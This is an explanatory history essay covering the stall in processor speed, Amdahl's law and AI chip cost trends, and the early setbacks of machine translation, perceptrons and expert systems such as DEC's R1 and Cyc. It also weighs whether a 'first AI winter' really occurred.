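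Estimates of the slowdown vary. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, collected growth estimates much lower than the 23% in the table. Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted 19% a year but thought the true figure was closer to 5%. A graph from Chuck Moore of AMD suggested that speed had recently begun to fall. Nvidia sold graphics chips as an alternative to the ordinary processor, so Dally had a reason to be pessimistic. But nobody in the dispute thought that speed was still improving at the old rate.

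### Many cores and Amdahl's law

Chipmakers still got twice as many transistors with each generation, and they used the extra ones to add cores. Dennard and his co-authors projected in 2006 that two further generations would fit four times as many cores on a chip, each about 32% faster, with no increase in total power, if the voltage was lowered slightly. Holding the voltage constant would have made each core twice as fast but quadrupled the heat per square millimetre.

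Extra cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes on one core. Of these, 95 minutes are work that any number of cores can share, and 5 minutes are steps that must happen in order. With 16 cores, the shared part takes 95/16, or about 6 minutes, and the rest still takes 5. The task now takes about 11 minutes, a speed-up of roughly nine. With a million cores it would still take just over 5 minutes, so no number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

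$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

Here $S$ is the speed-up, $p$ is the share of the work that can run in parallel, and $N$ is the number of cores.

Under the old arrangement, a new generation made each transistor about 40% faster, and designers gained roughly another 40% in speed by using more of them. Four generations therefore made every program about 15 times as fast, even if nobody had touched it in years. Doubling the cores for four generations gives 16, which makes a program that is 95% parallel nine times as fast and one that is half parallel less than twice as fast. Somebody has to rewrite either program first. Preshing recalls an article by the software engineer Herb Sutter whose title refers to this loss of automatic speedups, *The Free Lunch Is Over*.

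Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size, but people with bigger machines often take on bigger tasks. If the parallel part of the example grows 16-fold while the part that runs in order stays at 5 minutes, one core would need 1,525 minutes and 16 cores would need 100, a speed-up of more than 15. The law therefore limits someone who wants the same spreadsheet to recalculate sooner much more than someone who wants to train a larger neural network.

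### Why neural networks escaped

In one layer of a neural network, the total that arrives at unit $j$ is

$$y_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the number from unit $i$ and $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection between them. (The network then applies a simple function to each total.) A layer of 4,096 units that receives input from 4,096 others has about 17 million connections. If the network handles 1,024 training examples together, the layer needs about 17 billion multiplications, and none of them depends on the result of another. Adding 4,096 products in pairs takes only 12 rounds. The steps that must happen in order are the passage from one layer to the next and from one adjustment of the strengths to the next, and these are few beside the multiplications.

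A graphics processing unit (GPU) suits this work, although engineers designed it for video games, where a computer has to calculate the colours of millions of dots many times a second using the same formula for each. A GPU therefore has many simple arithmetic units, and a single instruction operates a whole group of them in step. An ordinary core uses much of its silicon and power to predict branches and reorder instructions, which a GPU mostly does not do. The games market funded this development before AI researchers had much use for it, and the 2012 image-recognition result that made deep learning famous came from a network trained on two gaming cards.

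Chips built only for neural networks go further in the same direction. Google's first such chip, in service since 2015, has a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers and ran at 0.7 gigahertz, less than a fifth of the frequency of the fastest Pentium 4. On six of Google's common tasks, it was about 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor of its day and used less than half the power. It gains efficiency by using 8-bit numbers, where an ordinary processor handles 32 or 64 bits. That is precise enough for neural networks, though not for a payroll program.

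The stall helped these chips succeed. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, says that cheap general-purpose processors had held back other designs for decades because they soon overtook even technically superior rivals. The formula that described IBM's superconducting project, $T = \ln A / g$, shows how much changed. When ordinary processors improved by 52% a year, a special chip with a tenfold advantage would have lost it in five and a half years if its makers did not improve it. At 3% a year, the advantage lasts 78 years. By 2015 it was therefore reasonable to invest in an unusual chip even if its underlying technology was no better, which would have been a poor bet in 1995.

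Some of the work in AI is still sequential, though. An LLM can process all the pieces of a training text at once, but it writes its answers one piece at a time, because each piece depends on those before it. Companies keep their chips busy by answering many users at once, which raises total output but doesn't speed up each answer by the same factor. A reasoning model that works through thousands of steps before it answers has a long sequential part, so Amdahl's law again limits how much parallel hardware can speed it up.

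### What a dollar and a watt buy today

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 66%. Epoch divides the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. It counts an operation on 8-bit numbers as half an operation on 16-bit ones, so chipmakers can't raise the figure just by using less precise arithmetic.

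The gains came in bursts. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year. Someone who looked at the data that summer could easily have concluded that progress had stalled. Then Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most of the spending, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. Over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price. That is again an average gain of about 49% a year in performance per dollar over nine years.

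On Nordhaus's logarithmic scale, a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar is a 40% yearly fall in cost, against his post-war average of 45%. The comparison is loose, because Epoch AI uses the peak performance on the makers' specification sheets, and real programs achieve less. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which slightly overstates the chips' performance per dollar. Still, the cost of calculation for AI seems to be falling at about the normal post-war pace, though much more slowly than in the fastest years.

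Efficiency has improved at a similar rate. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the trend in its title but predates the sale of Blackwell chips. Nvidia rates the P100 at 300 watts and the GB300 at about 1,400, so the newer chip does roughly 40 times as much computation per watt, an improvement of about 50% a year. It also gives off nearly five times as much heat. Data centres remove that heat by pumping liquid through the racks, which few people would want to do at a desk. The heat limit that stopped the Pentium 4 is therefore partly economic, and buyers of AI chips will pay to raise it.

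According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has doubled about every five months since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has doubled about every 20 months. Better chips account for only one in four of the doublings in training compute, and the rest come from larger budgets and longer training runs. If chips stopped improving, training runs could keep growing for as long as companies were willing to spend more. If spending levelled off instead, better chips alone would give about a quarter of the present pace.

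Growth in the speed of single processors stalled in the mid-2000s, and more than twenty years later nothing has restored the old rate. The amount of calculation a dollar buys kept growing for work that can be divided into many parts and run at the same time. Neural networks, which hardly anyone thought important in 2003, benefited because their calculations can be divided this way. A forecaster that year who expected computing to overcome its next obstacle would have been right about them but wrong about most of the software on personal computers.

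## Did the early failures of machine translation and neural networks stop AI research?

Machine translation and neural networks both ran into trouble in the mid-1960s, but it is much less clear that AI research as a whole froze. American agencies stopped paying for machine translation after 1966, and by then most of the leading neural-network groups were giving up too. In 1973 an official report strongly criticized AI research in Britain. Popular histories often join these events into a "first AI winter" that froze the whole field from about 1974 to 1980.

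### The end of American money for machine translation

On January 7, 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed the press in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Their program had a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. Codes attached to the words determined when it swapped two words and which of two English equivalents it used. The team had chosen the sentences to suit the program. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years.

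Ten years later, the research's sponsors, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to evaluate it, with John Pierce of Bell Labs as chair. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation, and that the government had no shortage of translators. It saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and recommended spending on linguistics and on tools for human translators instead.

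American funding for machine translation then dried up, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM). In 1968 the researchers' professional society dropped "machine translation" from its name and became the Association for Computational Linguistics.

ALPAC had weighed machine translation against its price, but had not shown that the approach was a dead end. Rule-based translation survived where rough output was enough or the texts were simple. From 1970 the US Air Force used a program called Systran to produce rough translations of Russian texts, and from 1977 a Canadian system translated weather bulletins, which are repetitive and use few words. But adding more rules did not produce good translations of ordinary text. Statistical methods eventually did better, but IBM began applying them to translation only in the late 1980s, according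 to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column *Between the Booms*. For general translation, the gap between ALPAC's report and IBM's work was therefore more than twenty years.

Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* describes the 250-word vocabulary as an achievement of early neural nets, but the Georgetown program contained no neural network. Neural networks had a separate history, with different sponsors and a much more precise technical problem.

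### How a perceptron learns

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, designed the best-known early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first machine as having a grid of 20 by 20 light sensors, 512 "association units" and eight output units. Each association unit received signals from at most 40 sensors through fixed wiring. Only the connections from the association units to the outputs could change, so researchers call this a single-layer perceptron.

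An output unit adds up its incoming signals, weighted by connection strength, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, it fires when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the strengths and $\theta$ is the threshold.

The strengths change only when the machine makes a mistake. If the unit should have fired and didn't, the procedure raises the strength of every connection that carried a signal and lowers the threshold. If the unit fired when it shouldn't have, it does the opposite. For example, a unit can learn "and", which means firing only when both inputs are 1. The strengths and threshold start at zero and change by 1 at a time, and the procedure cycles through the four possible inputs in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. After ten corrections, the strengths are 2 and 1, the threshold is 2, and the unit makes no more mistakes.

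Rosenblatt proved that whenever some setting of the strengths performs the task, the procedure finds one after a finite number of corrections. But for some very simple tasks, no such setting exists.

The standard example is "exclusive or", where the unit should fire if exactly one of the inputs is 1. That makes four requirements:

| Inputs | Should the unit fire? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | $0 \le \theta$ |
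| 1, 0 | yes | $w_1 > \theta$ |
| 0, 1 | yes | $w_2 > \theta$ |
| 1, 1 | no | $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$ |

Adding the second and third gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. The first makes $\theta$ zero or more, so $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, and therefore $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the fourth. No amount of training can find suitable strengths, because none exist.

The problem is worse with more than two inputs. A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, 104 of the 256 functions of three, and 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four, which is under 3%. J. K. Hawkins warned in a 1961 review that the share becomes vanishingly small as inputs are added.

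Hawkins also knew that the remedy was to put another unit between the inputs and the output. In one version, this "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output with a strength of −2. The two direct connections each have a strength of 1, and the output has a threshold of 0.5. If one input is active, the total is 1, so the output fires. If both are active, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output doesn't fire.

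But somebody had to choose those numbers by hand. The training rule requires the correct output for each unit it adjusts, and the examples supply this for the output unit but not for hidden units. If a network with hundreds of hidden units makes a mistake, any of them might have caused it. By the early 1960s, researchers in the field knew this was the problem to solve.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

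Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Two-input "exclusive or" was too easy to show the perceptron's limits, because one of Rosenblatt's fixed association units could receive both inputs and do the job of the hidden unit. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the picture the association units would have to receive input from.

They reasoned that a perceptron is interesting only if it combines many small pieces of local evidence. If one unit needs input from the whole picture, the difficult part of the task has just moved into that unit. They proved that computing parity, which means determining whether the number of black dots is odd or even, requires at least one association unit to receive a signal from every sensor. For connectedness, which means determining whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of sensors that a unit must take input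 from grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

They also considered units that each cover only a small circle of the grid. Take a disconnected figure so long that no unit covers both ends, and suppose that changing either end alone connects it but changing both leaves it disconnected. Let $L$ be the total signal from units that cover the left end, $R$ the total from those that cover the right end, and $M$ the total from the rest. The perceptron classifies the figure as connected when $L + R + M > \theta$. To get both single changes right, changing the left end must raise $L$, and changing the right end must raise $R$. Changing both ends then raises the total even further above the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in "exclusive or", but on a task that matters more for vision.

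Minsky and Papert proved these limits only for networks with one layer of adjustable connections. They wrote just a short passage about deeper networks, giving their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might yet find a powerful theorem about learning in such networks.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a review the next year that people can't see parity either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. This is a good answer if the perceptron is a model of human perception, but a weaker one if it is meant to be a useful machine, since Minsky and Papert had pointed out that ordinary computer programs solve both tasks easily. Block's better point was that Rosenblatt's group had only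 ever treated the single layer as a first step.

### Did the book kill neural networks?

Olazaran interviewed people who had worked on neural networks in the 1960s and found that most of them had left the subject before Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. He was testing what had become the standard story, that the book stopped this research. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it had put a stop to them.

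Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford was one of the strongest in neural networks. In 1962 Widrow reported some success in training a small network with two adjustable layers, but years of attempts produced no general method for training multilayer networks. "I couldn't imagine anything to do it," he told Olazaran. Around 1965 he moved to adaptive antennas, which adjust themselves to suppress a jamming signal. The learning rule that he and Marcian Hoff had developed for neural networks worked very well in these antennas, and engineers later used it in modems and telephone echo cancellers.

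By 1965 or 1966, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was running out of money for Minos, a neural-network machine whose designers could not train a second layer. The team hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's students, to teach them the programming language LISP. They lobbied the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, for up to two years before it agreed to pay for Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions with explicit symbols and rules. Charles Rosen, who ran the group, recalled that some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew his team had worked on neural networks.

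In his last years, Rosenblatt was still building a perceptron, named Tobermory, that was supposed to see, hear and speak. But his main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, typically had only $40,000 or $50,000 for a project. ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions, but he never won its support. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

Olazaran calls the book the "last push" in a decline that was well under way. The dates support him, but they don't rule out Minsky's influence, since he had published his criticisms as early as 1961 and had advised SRI as a consultant. Many of the book's arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so they could have done damage years before it was published. The interviews also took place more than twenty years later, when neural networks were fashionable again and researchers had little reason to say that a book had scared them off.

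Olazaran (1996) goes further in a later article, *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, arguing that the verdict against neural networks became official because the rival approach, symbolic AI, was establishing itself and needed legitimacy. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by rules. His argument explains well why people read a theorem about single-layer networks as a verdict on all neural networks. Papert (1988) himself complained that the field had appropriated the book as proof that neural nets were universally bad.

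It explains less well why Widrow stopped. Olazaran insists that nothing in the technical record forced anyone to give up. Strictly speaking that is true, because nobody had proved that deeper networks couldn't be trained. But several good groups had spent years on that problem without solving it, and Widrow had another subject where his methods worked. People in that position usually leave, whatever their opponents write. The book probably mattered more for people who might otherwise have entered the field, since a student choosing a subject in 1970 would have heard that the question was settled.

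### How neural networks came back

A few people kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg, who worked on mathematical models of the brain. Related research also continued under the name "pattern recognition". Haigh cites historical work showing that pattern recognition had long been a largely separate community, much of it in engineering schools, where AI researchers' opinions mattered less.

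The first answer to the training problem that drew much attention was the Boltzmann machine, which Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski developed in the early 1980s using ideas from the physics of heat. Its units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the signals they receive. Training alternates between two phases. The first holds the inputs and correct outputs fixed and strengthens connections between units that are on together. The second holds only the inputs fixed, lets the network run freely, and weakens connections between units that are on together. The changes cancel out once the network behaves the same way in both phases. This method trained hidden units, which Minsky and Papert had doubted anyone could usefully do, but it was very slow.

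Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams described in *Nature* in 1986, was more practical. A small change in a connection usually doesn't affect the output of an all-or-nothing unit, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the connection. The method replaces this unit with one whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so that every small change has a small effect whose size can be found with calculus.

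The procedure turns the error at each output unit into an error signal and works backwards from there. For a hidden unit $j$ with output $h_j$, the error signal is

$$\delta_j = h_j(1-h_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is the error signal of each unit $k$ that it feeds and $w_{kj}$ is the strength of the connection to that unit. A hidden unit therefore takes a share of the blame for each later error in proportion to its influence on it. The factor $h_j(1-h_j)$ is largest when the unit is undecided, at 0.5, and close to zero when it is firmly on or off. If a unit with an output of 0.5 feeds two others with strengths of 2 and −1, and their error signals are 0.1 and 0.05, its own is 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.05), or about 0.04. Each connection into the unit then changes in proportion to this number and to the signal that it carried.

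Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, backpropagation is not guaranteed to succeed. It can settle on connection strengths that are not the best, or even good. Minsky and Papert had suggested that a powerful convergence theorem might make deeper networks viable. Backpropagation had no such theorem, but researchers adopted it because it worked well enough on problems they cared about.

Single-layer networks went about twenty years without a trainable successor, from around 1965, when the main groups got stuck, to 1986, or 17 years counting from the publication of *Perceptrons*. Neural networks had still not overtaken symbolic AI by 1986, when expert systems were at the height of their boom. The first prominent commercial use came in 1996, when NCR built a neural network from Bell Labs into its cheque-reading machines.

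Some of the delay was avoidable. In the 1970s Paul Werbos worked out a very similar procedure, which he called dynamic feedback, and tried without success to interest others in applying it to neural networks. Olazaran attributes their lack of interest to resistance left over from the perceptron controversy. If someone had taken up the idea in the mid-1970s, the delay might have been half as long.

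The price of computing probably accounts for some of the rest. By Nordhaus's rates, a calculation cost about 340 times as much in 1965 as in 1985. Backpropagation needs many passes through its examples, so even a researcher with the right formula in 1965 could have afforded only very small experiments. Hardware kept improving for reasons unrelated to neural networks, and in 1986 neural network researchers benefited from all the accumulated improvement at once.

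### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside AI, to assess the field. According to Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned the assessment to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI.

Lighthill's 1973 report divided AI research into three parts. He approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models that helped to explain the brain. He objected to the ambitious work in between, including general-purpose robots, which was supposed to unite the other two in a science of machine intelligence. He thought automation and brain research each had their own purpose, but that AI researchers had mostly promised a link between them rather than shown one.

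His main technical argument was that the combinatorial explosion would make programs that did well on toy problems fail on real ones. A program that has ten options at each step faces 100 possible sequences after two steps and ten billion after ten. Each further step multiplies the work by ten, so a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead. At about the same time, theorists showed that many standard problems in planning and reasoning belong to a class for which nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. But these limits apply to blind search and to the hardest cases. A program with some knowledge of its subject can ignore most of the options, and much AI research in the 1970s went into supplying that knowledge.

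The report seriously harmed AI research in Britain. Michie's laboratory lost much of its support, and few other universities kept sizeable AI groups. The government did not fund the field on a large scale again until 1983, when it launched the Alvey programme of computing research.

The Lighthill report's influence abroad is harder to establish. Olazaran connects it with cuts to American robotics, including Shakey, and it is usually said to have prompted funders elsewhere to ask harder questions. Haigh doubts that an attack on one controversial laboratory could have caused an international collapse. By then, Congress had also turned against open-ended research at the Pentagon's expense, because it was worried about the military's hold on universities during the Vietnam War. The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required research to have direct military relevance, and Haigh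 describes 1973 legislation that barred ARPA in particular from funding anything else. The leading American laboratories would probably have lost some of their freedom even without the report.

### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh argues that the story of a decade-long freeze in AI research comes from a few famous laboratories. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had received ARPA money with little formal review and few conditions, so the change in funding affected them most, and their researchers and graduates later wrote the memoirs. Haigh looked for measures that covered researchers elsewhere.

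The better of his two measures is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. Its membership grew about 19% a year before the report and 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978, when one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

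His other measure is how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's collection of digitised books. Growth in its use stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories describe as a golden age, but recovered by 1970 and continued through the supposed winter. This is consistent with other evidence: nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national association in 1979.

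These figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse, but they measure interest, not money or results. Joining SIGART cost little, and many members were programmers or academics in other fields who wanted to follow the news. Haigh presents his data only as a first step, and he accepts that the most visible laboratories may have suffered. Nothing he found rules out a fall in research grants while membership rose. AI also lost standing within computer science. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon won the Turing Award, the discipline's highest honour, in 1975. No AI researcher won it for 19 years after that, while nine theorists did.

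Still, Haigh has the stronger case if "AI winter" means that the field as a whole shrank. The heavy losses were more local. Machine translation lost its American sponsors, neural networks lost most of their researchers for twenty years, and Britain lost about a decade of large-scale support. The field withstood these losses because symbolic AI was already established when the other two approaches failed. SRI's engineers learned LISP and built a robot without having to wait for a successor to neural networks.

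The growth of AI research after these failures supports the argument from precedent if progress means the amount of research, but much less if it means capability, because the people who moved to symbolic AI mostly worked on different problems from the ones they had left. By 1978 the field had nearly tripled in five years, yet very few SIGART members could have explained how to train a hidden unit in a neural network, and hardly anyone in the United States was paid to work on machine translation of Russian.

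## What did the collapse of expert systems end, and what survived it?

Many of the researchers who gave up on neural networks in the 1960s moved to symbolic AI, which itself failed about twenty years later. Its best-known product in the 1980s was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human experts. Companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, but most had withdrawn their funding by the early 1990s. Of the early failures in AI, this is the closest precedent for a failure of LLMs, because the failed approach had been leading the field.

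### A chain of if-then rules

An expert system keeps its rules separate from its inference engine, a general program that decides which rule to apply next. A program that checks orders for computers might have rules like these (a simplified example):

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and every backplane is full, add a backplane (a board with slots for other boards).
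3. If a backplane has no place and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive for a machine with no room left in it. At first only rule 1 applies. It adds a controller, which triggers rule 2. Rule 2 adds a backplane, which triggers rule 3, and the order grows from one item to four. Nobody programmed this sequence. The engine rechecks all the rules after every change, so someone can add a rule about printers without deciding where in the program it belongs.

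Working from facts to conclusions like this is called forward chaining. Medical programs such as Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, used backward chaining. They started from a possible diagnosis, looked for rules that could establish it, and then for the facts those rules needed.

### What R1 did for Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) offered so many options for its computers that most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where about 90 components should go. DEC had tried several times to write an ordinary program to do this and failed. In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem for DEC's VAX computers with a rule-based program called R1, which DEC later renamed XCON.

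McDermott explained in *The Formative Years* that a typical order took R1 about 1,000 steps, with an average of three choices at each. That makes $3^{1000}$ possible sequences, a number with 478 digits, and is the kind of combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had said would defeat AI programs. R1 rarely had to search through these sequences because its rules contained enough knowledge of the components to make an acceptable choice at each step.

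Late in 1979, DEC tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders and had six experts check the results. R1 made 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details finer than DEC's staff normally worked out. DEC began using R1 regularly in January 1980 and later boasted that R1 and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to Thomas Haigh's column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

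R1 did worse in its first year than the test had suggested. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes. Three were faults in R1's rules or its data on components, and the other two were wrong input and confusion by the person reporting. If each report had a single cause, R1 was at fault in about a quarter of orders, but DEC had expected it to get at least 90% right.

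DEC and Carnegie Mellon responded by adding rules. The later figures here come from *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a DEC employee, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules in R1 |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1985 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

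### Why adding rules stopped paying

R1 could configure simple orders with its first 250 rules, and McDermott guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules, because the special cases required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. DEC's experts could not list these cases in advance. They recalled a rule when they saw R1 break it, so the only way to collect their knowledge was to run the program, show them its mistakes and write more rules. The experts swore that they had fully explained two parts of the job, but they had left things out.

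Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, insisted that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. R1 needed 6,200 rules for a very narrow job, and DEC still hadn't finished adding more.

Maintaining R1 cost more than building it. Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of its rules changed every year, which comes to some 3,100 changes, or 12 every working day. Products changed, and DEC kept expanding the work R1 was meant to do. Of the 350 or so rules added in the second half of 1980, only about 100 filled gaps in the knowledge R1 was already supposed to contain. The others let it handle incomplete orders, customers with special requirements, and floor plans.

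In 1981 McDermott reported that new abilities could be added to R1 with almost no change to its existing rules. By 1987 R1 still performed well enough, but it had become so hard to change that DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language. One reason is that rules with overlapping conditions can interfere with each other. A set of 250 rules contains about 31,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, which prevented most pairs from interfering, but anyone changing a rule still had to know which others it might block.

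DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain R1 themselves. The company then set up a training programme with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost less than $12 million a year, so if DEC's figure for the savings is roughly right, R1 was still a bargain. But few companies had a problem worth $40 million a year. Many bought expert-system software to save on scarce experts, then found that the specialists they had to hire to run it were also scarce.

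Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they gave unreliable answers at or beyond the edge of their knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), writing at the height of the boom, give a good reason for this in *Expert Systems*. Programs that reasoned from first principles were too slow for large problems on the computers of the day, so practical systems relied on ready-made tactics and knowledge that experts had already put into words. These systems had no other method to use when a case came up that no expert had thought of.

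R1 also couldn't learn from its cases, so after thousands of orders it knew only what people had written into it. In his AAAI-26 conference paper *Implications for AI Research*, Ted Senator (2026) lists this among the reasons people came to see expert systems as a failed technology. He adds that many of these systems handled only a small part of someone's job. A doctor spends little time on diagnosis, so a program that diagnoses well doesn't save the doctor much work.

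Nobody kept year-to-year benchmark scores for expert systems, so we can't date their stall the way we can for processors. The best evidence that they stalled is the rising cost of each improvement.

### Lisp machines

Most expert systems ran on software written in Lisp, the usual language of AI research, which ordinary computers ran slowly. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that came out of MIT, sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, as did Texas Instruments.

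Senator blames the decline of Lisp machines on general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo, which had far more customers to share the cost of development. Ordinary processors were improving by 52% a year, so a Lisp machine that ran Lisp programs three times as fast as they did would have lost its lead in about two and a half years unless its makers improved it. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, according to Wikipedia. Software companies rewrote their tools in languages such as C, which ran on almost any computer, so customers could keep their rules after Lisp machines had gone.

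### Japan's Fifth Generation and America's reply

The Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and ran it through a new institute called ICOT. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* described logical inference from stored knowledge as the core of future computing. The institute chose logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out the steps, and set out to build computers that would run such programs on many processors in parallel.

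The project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). That is about $38 million a year over eleven years, slightly less than DEC said it was saving a year with R1 and its companion. ICOT used the money to build five models of parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors (IPSJ Computer Museum).

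Wolfgang Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) credited ICOT with showing that logic could serve as a single, efficient framework for designing hardware and software together, and that parallel processing brought enormous gains. These were real achievements, but computer makers did not rebuild their industry around logic programming. The machines were very good at making inferences, but supplying the knowledge they needed was still the harder problem.

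Feigenbaum had presented the Japanese project to Americans as a serious economic threat. In 1983 the Pentagon's ARPA, by then called DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. It justified the programme to Congress by promising military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware.

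The decade from 1985 to 1995 was an unusually clean test of that assumption, because the cost of a calculation fell faster than in any other decade in Nordhaus's data. Expert systems still declined, because a faster computer applies rules more quickly but doesn't write them. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and then turned towards high-performance numerical computing. The programme's speech recognition work, which depended less on hand-written knowledge, went well.

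At a conference in 1984, when the boom was still growing, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because the vehicles failed, Japan would abandon its project, every start-up would fail, and nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people were already calling this prospect the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought it unlikely, but the parts about the vehicles and the money turned out to be right. The part about the start-ups was too gloomy. Senator traces four of the best-known expert-system companies, Teknowledge, Inference, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp, and all survived in some form until at least 1998.

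### Cyc and common sense

Doug Lenat proposed to fix the brittleness of expert systems by writing down everything that experts leave out because everybody knows it. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge would take his project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), about 2,000 person-years, after which the system would know enough to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. If he had been right, the bottleneck in extracting knowledge from experts would have been temporary.

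Lenat started Cyc in 1983 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an industrial consortium set up to counter the Japanese. Haigh reports that he had 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those figures may describe MCC as a whole, since 400 people would have completed Lenat's 2,000 person-years in five years. When MCC began to break up in 1994, a private company took over Cyc, and the project continues today. Its knowledge base has grown to 30 million rules, nearly 5,000 times as many as R1 had in 1987.

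Cyc never learned to read well enough to replace the people writing its rules. Haigh thinks this was partly because nobody could make one consistent knowledge base out of so many everyday truths. Much of what people know holds only in context. For instance, a dead person can't own a house, except in the months before the estate is settled, or in a ghost story. Cyc is about as close as the history of AI comes to a fair test of whether an approach is a dead end, because its developers kept working on it for decades. Even so, a defender could say that they never put in enough effort, or that they represented the knowledge in the wrong form.

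### Where the rules went

In Senator's view, the dead end was the stand-alone AI system, and more widespread technologies absorbed expert systems. Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products. This suited large organisations, where many people handle parts of the same transaction. Several agents may change one airline booking over several days, for example, so the rules have to work on a central, shared record.

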